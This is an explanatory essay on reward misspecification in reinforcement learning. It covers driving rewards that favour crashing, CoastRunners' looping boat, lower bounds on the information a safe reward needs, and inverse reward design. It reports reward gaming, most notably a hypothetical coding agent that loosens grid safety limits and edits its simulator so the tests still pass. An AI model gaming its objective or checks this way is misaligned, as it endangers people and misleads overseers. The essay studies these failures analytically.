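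In a separate, more telling experiment without participants, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, using the same algorithm with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8. The rankings of the functions under the two discount factors were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One function produced about 94,000 fed steps out of a possible 400,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

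The reward values a designer settles on through trial and error partly reflect what worked with her algorithm, so reading them literally means attributing to her opinions she does not hold.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

The same thing happens in research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Eight research teams explained how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. The review examined eight of these 13 papers closely, and none offered a guarantee, as potential-based shaping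 does, that the hints did not change which policy was best.

Knox and colleagues then compared the reward for a car that stays parked with the reward for one that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Staying parked is clearly better, but of the nine functions for which they could calculate totals, seven gave the crash a higher total. The reward for making progress can exceed a modest crash penalty.

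The other two functions failed a subtler test. By the continuity axiom, there must be some chance of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a function gives 0 for staying parked, +10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash halfway. The balance falls where $10p - 90(1-p) = 0$, so $p$ is 90%, and the function favours driving as long as the car completes more than nine trips for each crash. With one-kilometre trips that is one crash every 9.5 kilometres. Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the published functions and compared the results with American accident figures. Not one of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16-year-old or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where the comparison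 is unfair.)

Probably none of these researchers thought crashing was better than parking. A light crash penalty has a practical use, because a heavy one can teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Watching a trained car drive also doesn't prompt the designer to check whether it should have driven at all. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true objective first and keeping any training aids separate, so that the aids can be phased out as the car improves. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) builds on their comparison test by proposing a metric of how well the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person with a stake in the outcome, though the metric is only as reliable as the preferences that person supplies.

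### Automating the loop

Language models now write many reward functions for simulated robots, but the design loop has stayed much the same. Eureka, an early system of this kind, has a language model write several reward functions, trains a policy on each, keeps the function with the best result and asks the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records one round in which eight functions for a button-pressing task all ran without errors but produced success rates from 0% to 89%. Functions from such systems usually lead to much higher scores than functions written by people.

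Robots with higher scores did not always behave as intended. Two of the researchers rated videos of the trained robots. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned comparable rewards, so training alone does not explain the mismatch. In another task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well although it once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

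A force like that is hard to see on video. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task agreed closely with the benchmark's scores for simple manipulation (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). The study had only two raters, but the same problem arises whenever someone designs a reward by watching the resulting behaviour, because an evaluator, human or model, can approve only of what it can see.

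Describing the goal in more detail doesn't seem to be enough either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they had in mind for tasks that included setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. The reward functions it wrote were often no closer to that reward than those it wrote with no description.

### CoastRunners

The boat race that ended in an endless loop is the best-known case of two candidate objectives that seemed to agree until an agent was trained. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress round it. The researchers assumed that points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in a benchmark for racing games.

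In a boat-racing game, one reward function might count points and another might reward finishing quickly. A boat that drives the course hits targets on the way, so the two functions rank ordinary races in broadly similar ways, and a designer thinking only of ordinary races could have chosen either. An agent rewarded for points found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The points function ranks this policy above ordinary racing, even though it is worthless under the finishing function.

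Alice's robot failed on a new map, though here the map stayed the same. People had no reason to circle in the lagoon, but training explored policies the researchers had never imagined and kept those that earned more points. A development environment is therefore narrower than a set of maps, because a designer can know a map completely and still have seen only a few of the things an agent could do there.

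DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward not based on a potential. If the boat had instead earned reward for moving forward along the course and lost it for moving back, each lap of the lagoon would have added no net reward. To make that change, the designer must already know that finishing is the goal, and here she would also have had to suspect that the points were a poor stand-in for it.

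A mathematical result suggests that such loopholes are hard to rule out in advance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a sum of how often it visits each state, weighted by the state's reward. Outside those two cases, some change in behaviour always raises one sum and lowers the other. The result does not show that training will find that change, and some unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is limited.

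OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback from a person watching might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. One comparison between the looping boat and an ordinary race would have distinguished the two reward functions, but someone had to see or imagine the loop before they could ask for that comparison.

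## How many bits a safe reward function would need

OpenAI's researchers could have learned from one well-chosen comparison that points were the wrong reward for their boat. An agent that runs a power grid or a company's software can go wrong in far more ways than a boat in a small game, and its designer has to give it enough information to rule out the disastrous ones. Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of bits this takes, and they argue that the number is prohibitive for a very capable agent. The proof is short, but the size of the bound depends heavily on assumptions about human preferences.

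### Why normative information is scarce

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI X-risk Research Podcast, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the paper about Alice's robot, contrasted normative information with what he called objective information, about how the world will unfold. Better sensors and computers let a system collect more objective information, but normative information still has to come from people.

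Hadfield-Menell gave two reasons why people can supply only so much normative information. One is the limit that Alice ran into with lava, and he added that truly strange situations are hard even to imagine without having lived through something similar. The other is that people produce this information by working out what they want and what kind of world they want to live in, which takes time and can be unpleasant. He therefore expects even an ideal collaboration between a person and a machine to stop before the machine has learned all of the person's preferences. To illustrate the imbalance, he cited Alex Hanna, then at Google Research, who observed that a large language model can have trillions of parameters while only hundreds of decisions go into selecting its data.

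*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats the same limit as a channel of bounded capacity. A person's values shape an internal judgement, which the person must then express as a signal, such as a rating. The paper derives a lower bound on the error of any system trained on such signals, and more data does not reduce that bound.

### The model and its two baselines

Marklund and colleagues ask how much normative information a safe reward function would need. In their model, an outcome is everything that follows from deploying the agent. For a coding agent, that would be the whole future sequence of prompts, data and logs. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message of $k$ bits about $r^*$, which could be a reward written in code, a set of human ratings or a written list of principles. The agent builds its proxy reward $\hat r$ from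 that message. It then learns perfectly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The length of the message and the mutual information between the two reward functions are related by

$$k \;\ge\; I(r^*;\hat r)$$

A message of $k$ bits can take at most $2^k$ forms, so it cannot resolve more than $k$ bits of uncertainty. Building $\hat r$ from the message can lose information about $r^*$ but cannot add any. A proxy that must share a million bits of information with the true reward therefore needs a message of at least a million bits. If the designer can vary the message's length, the average can be slightly shorter, by about 23 bits for a message of 2.3 million bits.

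Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define a catastrophe. The first, which they call the contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best a policy can do on average when it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. They picture a humanoid robot that, controlled by an untrained neural network, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. They think of $V_0$ as the value of the designer's situation before she deploys any AI.

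The second baseline assumes a competent agent with no information about what to aim for. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximises a reward model with random weights will rearrange the world to suit those weights, and people may not recognise the result. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from optimising such an uninformed reward function, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. In the situations the paper covers, both are close to zero and $V_0$ is well above them. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$.

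Under this definition, only a competent agent is dangerous. In the paper's example, an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the code still passes, which risks a grid-wide blackout. An untrained agent would struggle to get a single code change accepted.

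### The theorem

If the agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then under assumptions discussed below,

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

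The first factor depends on how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, and average that probability over the environments the agent might be in. The quantity $p_{\text{att}}$ is the largest of these averages across all outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues explain the divergence factor with a toy proof about how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome. Suppose eight of 1,024 outcomes are safe, and every set of eight is equally likely to be the safe one.

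1. Someone who knows nothing about $r^*$ gives each outcome the same chance of being the one chosen, 1 in 1,024.
2. Someone who knows $r^*$ chooses among the eight safe outcomes, each with a chance of 1 in 8.
3. The information needed is the logarithm of the ratio between these chances. The ratio is 128, and $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits.
4. The ratio is the same for all eight safe outcomes, so the average is also 7 bits.

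Naming one outcome out of 1,024 would take 10 bits. The designer needs only 7, because any of the eight safe outcomes will do. In general, the number of bits needed is the logarithm of the ratio of all outcomes to safe ones. When safe outcomes are very rare, the divergence factor is roughly $V^\dagger$ times this number.

The designer needs a contingency plan that lists several safe outcomes in order, because she writes her message before the agent knows its environment, and any one outcome may be unattainable there. If each outcome is attainable in one environment out of ten, the agent will on average have to go through ten outcomes to find one it can achieve. The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ is roughly the number of safe outcomes the plan must contain.

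The full proof combines the two factors. Suppose the chance is still one in ten, the threshold is 0.5, and a blindly chosen outcome has an average true reward of 0.01.

1. The proxy ranks all outcomes, and the agent aims for the highest one it can reach. Marklund and colleagues show that they can treat each proxy value as the best estimate of the true reward given the message, since replacing the proxy by that estimate never lowers performance or adds information.
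2. No outcome can come about more than 10% of the time. The agent therefore does best if it lands on each of its top ten outcomes 10% of the time, and its performance cannot exceed their average true reward.
3. To reach 0.5, the top ten must average at least 0.5. Ten outcomes picked blindly would average 0.01.
4. Treat each outcome as simply good or bad. A good one is 50 times as common in the top ten as under blind choice, which counts for $\log_2 50 = 5.64$ bits, and a bad one is about half as common, which counts for −0.99 bits. Half of the ten are good, so the average is 2.33 bits per outcome.
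5. Because the rewards of different outcomes are independent, knowing about one is no help with the next, and the costs add up to 23.3 bits. Making some of the ten better and others worse would not be cheaper.

If the best expected attainability is one in a million, the same arithmetic covers a million outcomes and gives 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. The baseline term of 0.01 would arise, for example, if about one outcome in 2,700 had a true reward of 1 and the rest had 0. A person's choice between two options carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million such choices. One person making a choice every minute, eight hours a day, would need about 19 working years to make that many, which a large company could pay for.

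A proxy can contain enough information and still be dangerous, because an error in one place can matter more than accuracy everywhere else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. When it succeeds, it reaches a means state, which gives a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the end state, which gives a large reward, and then return to the common state.

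Suppose the end is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A round trip takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward in the common state and at the end, but gives the means +1 instead of −1 because it leads to something good. Under the proxy, a round trip earns about 0.21 per step and staying at the means earns 1, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

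### From 0.3 megabytes to a million terabytes

For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes, far more than 0.3 megabytes. They reason that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and that the contingency plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. The table shows the inputs the formula needs to produce that estimate, with the threshold still at 0.5.

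| Baseline term | Best expected attainability | Divergence factor | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 165 bits | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | 1 in a million | 1 terabyte | 1 million terabytes |

The divergence factor grows only logarithmically as the baseline term shrinks, so the baseline must be extremely small to make the factor large. In the last row, the baseline term has about 4.8 trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit, and the bound is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits. If everyone on Earth answered one yes-or-no question per second, day and night, they would need about 32 years to supply that many bits.

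Safe outcomes could be this rare if nearly every possible log file described a disaster. But the estimate starts from the number of bits needed to specify one complete outcome, whereas the toy proof counts only the bits needed to find any safe outcome. The logs of a well-run grid can differ in many harmless ways, such as the exact times of prompts or the afternoon temperature. Each harmless variation adds safe outcomes, so fewer bits are needed to find one. If safety depended only on 1,000 on-off settings, each of which had to be right, one pattern in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would be safe, and the divergence factor would be at most about 500 bits, however long the logs were.

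The large estimate is justified only if safety depends on trillions of independent details, and the coding example does not show that it does. The smaller estimates require only that a capable agent could reach many kinds of outcome and that few of them are good.

### Do preferences generalise?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a ten-minute blackout is bad would learn nothing about an eleven-minute one. People's preferences are not independent in this way, and no method could learn them from examples if they were. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a similar general result for systems that choose among possible answers to a prompt. Its "alignment dimension" is the largest number of pairs of answers for which every combination of preferences is possible. If that number is infinite,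 nobody can learn the rewards reliably from a limited sample, because the preference on an unseen pair could still go either way. If preferences have enough structure, the number can be finite.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows an extreme form of generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and that the rewards of different groups are independent. Anything an agent learns about one outcome's reward therefore applies to the whole group. The bound has the same form as before, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome.

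They expect this to make little difference. They argue that in an environment without chance, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the factor of millions or billions remains.

This is the weakest step in the argument. A particular log file is hard to attain largely because it depends on details the agent cannot control, such as the weather, and these details also distinguish it from the other files in its group. In a hot summer, the agent can produce a safe record with high temperatures but not one with low temperatures. Different environments therefore let the agent reach different files in the same group, so the group is much easier to reach than any one file.

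Suppose a group has a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. At least one of them is then attainable in 63% of environments. The factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ drops from a million to about 1.6, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Real groups will lie between this case and the one in the paper. Because the formula uses the most attainable group, a single group that the agent can nearly always reach makes the bound small. The outcomes in which the grid carries on much as before could form such a group.

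A small lower bound leaves open whether a few bits are enough. Applying the theorem to a real system would require estimating how many independent kinds of outcome people care about and how often the agent could reach the best of them.

### Preferences and what the agent can reach

The theorem also assumes that $r^*$ is independent of the set of outcomes the agent can reach. This makes sense only for an agent that can reach many outcomes. If one outcome in 2,700 is good, as in the earlier case, and the agent can reach only 1,000, the chance that any of them is good is about 31%, so even a perfect reward function could not achieve the threshold of 0.5. The agent would have to be able to reach about 1,900 outcomes to make that threshold achievable.

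Weak agents do better than this in practice because the states they can reach resemble the present, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. In a November 2026 follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the state of the world contains information about human preferences: people have improved it in the past, they continue to improve it, and evolution has adapted them to it. The air contains the oxygen humans want, for example, even though nobody set the level. An office robot that can only move furniture starts in a room that people have furnished, and most of what it can do leaves the room about as good as it was.

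An agent that could change the composition of the atmosphere would not have this advantage, because few possible atmospheres are breathable. The independence assumption therefore becomes more realistic as agents become more capable. This supports the paper's main concern, even though the assumption is badly wrong for today's office robots.

The follow-up also replaces the two baselines. The new baseline value is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a very simple sequence of states that has no connection with human preferences, such as one where every state is random. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance has fallen from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 0.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, a robot that breaks a vase might reduce performance to 0.799, and one that wrecks a city might reduce it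 to 0.3. An agent that sets out to do harm would perform far worse than either, but Marklund and colleagues consider it the wrong comparison. People who cut down a rainforest are not trying to hurt the animals, and the animals fare better than they would if people were.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The theorem counts all the information that the proxy contains about the true reward, whatever its source. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like, fear and forbid. If that text has already supplied 2.2 million of the 2.3 million bits, the designer has to add only 100,000. If training had narrowed the true reward down to 1,000 equally likely candidates, ten bits from the designer would be enough to identify it, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

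The number of bits therefore depends on whose uncertainty the prior describes. In the first paper, the prior describes an agent that does not know $r^*$. In the follow-up, it describes a designer who could write down her preferences given enough time, but who does not yet know which program would express them. An agent that has read widely might start with far less uncertainty than this designer.

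There are several reasons not to count on this. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that language contains a lot of normative information, but that a system trained to predict text does not interpret it as normative. Knowing what people do is different from knowing what they want. He gave the example of a pattern of firing neurons that predicts someone's behaviour. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic that the person dislikes and cannot stop. Observation alone cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to add an assumption about what counts as a goal.

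A designer could try to supply it in one sentence that tells the model to do what a thoughtful person would approve of. The sentence is only a few hundred bits long, but its effect depends on how the model interprets it. Hadfield-Menell described such codes as informative and brittle. In one of his examples, a person stops trying to solve a maze and instead uses left and right turns to spell out her preferences in binary. She can convey anything this way, but if the robot decodes the turns differently, there is no limit to how badly it may behave. If she simply solves the maze as well as she can, she conveys less, but the robot's errors are related to her own mistakes. Mutual information measures how much a code can convey when the receiver reads it correctly, and does not include the risk of misreading.

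The candidates must also include the right reward function. Hadfield-Menell argued that many failures come from missing features, meaning things people care about that the system has no way to represent. A social network can measure how long people spend on it but not how much they regret that time. Filan added that a system can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth.

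If the rewards really are independent, reading does not help much. A training set of 100 terabytes would supply at most a ten-thousandth of the paper's estimate of a million terabytes. Reading is valuable because preferences are related to one another, which is the possibility that Theorem 1 excludes. Neither theorem measures how much a pretrained model gains from reading.

### An objective fixed in advance

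Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer sends one message and then stops. They write that this is clearly not the best approach, because the designer could correct the agent as it acts, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. An agent that learns its objective during use needs much less information at the start, because someone can tell it what to do in the environment it is in, so it doesn't need a plan for a million environments.

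Feedback still has to cover the right situations. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two worlds whose reward functions differ only in a small set of situations, where human feedback is also misleading. With a limited number of questions, no method can reliably tell the two worlds apart, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. The problem goes away if the questioner can choose to ask about those situations. Alice could not have done this before deployment because she had never thought of lava, but a robot at the edge of the lava can at least identify what to ask about.

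*Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises most approaches to the problem for assuming that a single objective can represent human preferences and that its authority does not change over time. If preferences change, even a complete message would go out of date, and the designer would have to keep adding to it.

### Getting by with few bits

If the designer can convey only a modest number of bits, Hadfield-Menell's advice was to "regularize certain aspects of your behavior by the amount of information" available about goals, for instance by limiting how fast a system changes the world. Marklund and colleagues prove a formal counterpart, which they call Goldilocks' Law.

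Their agent starts from $P_0$, an even spread over the best uninformed policies, and moves away from it only as far as the proxy reward justifies. The probability it gives to a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi)\;\propto\;P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the policy's expected proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores the proxy. As $\lambda$ grows, it concentrates on whichever of the starting policies scores highest.

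By Theorem 3, for any number of bits, however small, some proxy containing no more than that lets the agent beat the contemporary value at some $\lambda$ above zero. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof uses a proxy made mostly of noise, plus a small multiple of the true reward. For small $\lambda$, the noise pushes the agent towards good and bad policies equally often, so its effects cancel on average, leaving the effect of the true reward, which always pushes the agent towards better policies.

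Suppose an agent starts with two policies whose true values are 0.7 and 0.5, averaging 0.6, and the proxy contains a tenth of the true reward plus noise. According to the proof, the agent's average true value initially rises at a rate equal to the signal's share (0.1) times the variance of the true values (0.01), or 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$, which is a tiny gain. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy gives some improvement at some pressure, but it doesn't specify how much, and the designer would have to find that pressure.

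It also relies on the errors being unrelated to what she wants. A reward function that overvalues means to an end has a systematic error, which does not average out.

The limit on optimisation prevents catastrophe for a separate reason. If every policy's expected proxy reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent cannot make any policy more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely as it was at the start. With $\lambda = 5$ this factor is about 148, so a disastrous policy that began with a probability of one in a billion stays below one in six million. With $\lambda = 30$ the factor is about 10 trillion, and the limit gives no protection.

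Developers already restrict optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving away from its starting point or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. They also note that many deployed systems have stopped learning and are not explicitly maximising anything, so their theorems do not settle whether such systems are safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out a gap in the evidence on when to stop. Well-known lists of reward hacks record that an agent found an exploit during training, but usually not how the true reward changed as optimisation pressure increased.

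The limit applies to good policies as well as bad ones. If a policy that would cure a disease starts with a probability of one in a trillion, then at $\lambda = 5$ its probability can rise to at most about one in seven billion. To make the cure likely, the designer would have to raise $\lambda$ to about 27, which would also remove the limit on the disastrous policy.

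## Inferring the intended objective from the written reward

Limiting optimisation restricts an agent everywhere, even in situations that its designer tested thoroughly. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced with the story of Alice's robot, instead tries to identify the situations in which a written reward can be trusted. It infers what the designer could have wanted from the reward function she wrote, reversing her task of finding a function that will produce what she wants.

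### The designer as a source of evidence

The robot knows most of the inputs to the designer's problem: the development environment, the proxies she could have written, and how a robot would behave in that environment under each one. It does not know the true reward, but it has the proxy she wrote and a prior probability for each candidate true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict the reward functions to weighted sums of features. On Alice's map, the features are the kinds of cell. The dirt route has six dirt cells, no grass and one target, so with her weights of −0.1 for dirt, −0.3 for grass and +1 for the target, its total reward is 0.4.

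The key assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the development environment, as judged by the true reward. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ and $w^*$ are the weights of the proxy and the true reward, and $\tilde M$ is the development environment. The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature counts of the robot's behaviour there under the proxy, so $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is that behaviour's true worth to the designer. The constant $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses a good proxy. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always chooses one of the best. Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

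Suppose Alice has three reward functions to choose from. One sends the robot over the six cells of dirt, one sends it over the three cells of grass, and one leaves it at home. She writes the first. The robot starts with two equally likely candidates for what she wants, and it assumes $\beta = 10$.

| What Alice wants | Dirt route | Grass route | Staying at home | Chance she writes the dirt-route function |
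|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −0.1, grass −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Dirt −0.1, grass −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.7% |

In the first row, the exponentials are $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^1 = 2.7$ and $e^0 = 1$, and 54.6 is 93.6% of their sum. In the second row, the grass route contributes $e^7 = 1{,}096.6$, so the dirt route's share falls to 4.7%. With equal priors, Bayes' rule makes the robot 95% sure that Alice minds grass more than dirt. If the robot thought her much less reliable, with $\beta = 1$, it would be only 56% sure.

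The dirt route she chose is worth 0.4 under both candidates, so its value doesn't help distinguish them. The evidence comes from the route she rejected. If she minded grass no more than dirt, that route was worth 0.7, and a fairly reliable designer would seldom reject it for one worth 0.4.

### The normalising constant

The full posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)\,d\tilde w$$

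where $P(w)$ is the prior. The integral runs over every proxy Alice might have written, each with its own $\tilde\phi$. In the example, $\tilde Z$ was the sum of the exponentials, 58.3 for the first candidate and 1,152.2 for the second.

Without this constant, the robot would favour candidates that score every behaviour highly. Adding one point to every possible behaviour under the first candidate leaves Alice's preferences the same but multiplies the numerator by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The constant grows by the same factor and cancels it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that shifting all the feature values by a fixed amount leaves the posterior unchanged.

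With three proxies, the constant $\tilde Z$ is a sum of three terms. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies, and the robot must plan its behavior under each one to find that proxy's contribution. Standard sampling methods avoid calculating the overall scale of a posterior because they only compare candidates with one another, but $\tilde Z$ does not cancel in these comparisons because it differs from candidate to candidate. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable.

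One way round it is to draw a finite number of proxies at random, solve the planning problem once for each and reuse the results for every candidate:

$$\hat Z(w)=\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ holds the feature counts of the best behaviour under the $i$-th sampled proxy, and $\phi_w$ those of the best behaviour under the candidate itself. Adding the candidate improved the approximation. Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests a reason in his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour can score higher under $w$ than the one that is best for $w$. Adding the candidate requires solving one extra planning problem for each candidate.

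The other approximation adds up over routes instead of proxies:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\exp(w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}P(w)$$

where $\xi$ is a route through the development environment. If the robot always takes the same route, the fraction is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person who wanted $w$ would demonstrate that route. This is the usual model in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. Raising the fraction to the power $\beta$ has the same effect as watching $\beta$ separate demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would do in the development environment under the written reward, pretends that Alice showed it this behaviour $\beta$ times, and learns from the pretend demonstrations. The better it thinks she is at writing rewards, the more of them it pretends to have seen.

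In the example, the robot imagines ten demonstrations of the dirt route. A person who minds grass more than dirt would give each demonstration with probability 41%, and a person who minds them equally would do so with probability 33%. After ten demonstrations, Alice is 9.5 times as likely to be the first kind of person as the second. The robot is then 90% sure that she minds grass more, compared with 95% if it uses the exact constant.

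### At most log₂ K bits

The written weights $\tilde w$ affect the posterior only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produce. This limits how much information a written reward can carry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not calculate the limit, but it follows in three steps.

1. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour in the development environment lead to the same posterior.
2. Once the robot knows the behaviour, the weights can therefore add nothing about the true reward, so the mutual information between the true reward and the weights equals that between the true reward and the behaviour.
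3. An observation cannot carry more information than there is uncertainty about what it will be. If the available proxies can produce only $K$ different behaviours, that uncertainty is at most $\log_2 K$ bits.

$$I(w^*;\tilde w)=I(w^*;\tilde\phi)\le H(\tilde\phi)\le\log_2 K$$

Alice's map allows three behaviours, so her reward function conveys at most about 1.6 bits, although its three weights normally take 96 bits to store. In Marklund and colleagues' model, by contrast, the proxy depends on the true reward but not on the agent's environment, so no test map limits the information it can contain.

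The bound assumes a robot that always takes the best route. In the 2017 model, the robot sometimes takes a worse one, more often when two routes are close in value. Slightly different weights then lead to slightly different averages, so $K$ has no fixed limit. But proxies with nearly the same averages lead to nearly the same posterior, so extra digits in the weights add very little information.

IRD has to ignore real information for the same reason. One of the five reward functions in the earlier table that sent the robot over the dirt gave lava −100. If Alice had written that one on purpose, IRD would infer the same thing from it as from the one that gave lava zero, because her map had no lava. To use her warning, the robot would need to know that she had lava in mind.

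Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that reward functions are perhaps an information-dense way to communicate about rewards. The bound is compatible with this when $K$ is large. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, whereas a reward function for a robot arm with a million distinguishable movements could carry up to 20 bits. The dissertation adds a practical reason for writing rewards. Nobody could steer the motors of a seven-joint arm by hand, but a planner will produce a competent movement from a few reward weights.

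### Crossing the lava

Knowing that a reward is uncertain doesn't determine how to act. Suppose Alice's robot comes to a new map where it can reach the target over six cells of dirt, for a total reward of −0.6, or by a shortcut over two cells of lava. The robot assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible rewards for a cell of lava: −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Her test map had no lava, so her reward function gives the robot no reason to change these probabilities.

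| Value of a lava cell | Probability | Lava shortcut | Dirt route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| +0.5 | 1/3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.6 |
| Worst case | | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Both routes end on the target, so its reward doesn't affect the choice between them. A robot that plans using the average reward function crosses the lava. It would do the same if it were certain that lava has zero reward, because the average over a set of reward functions is itself a reward function. Inferring the uncertainty therefore doesn't change what the robot does.

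Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −1.0 for crossing the lava and −0.6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. It does so even if the lava is harmless, when the detour's reward is 0.6 lower, or if the lava has the best value the robot considers possible, when it is 1.6 lower. By the robot's own probabilities, the detour is 0.6 worse on average. Their 2017 paper acknowledges that such a robot also avoids potentially good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold".

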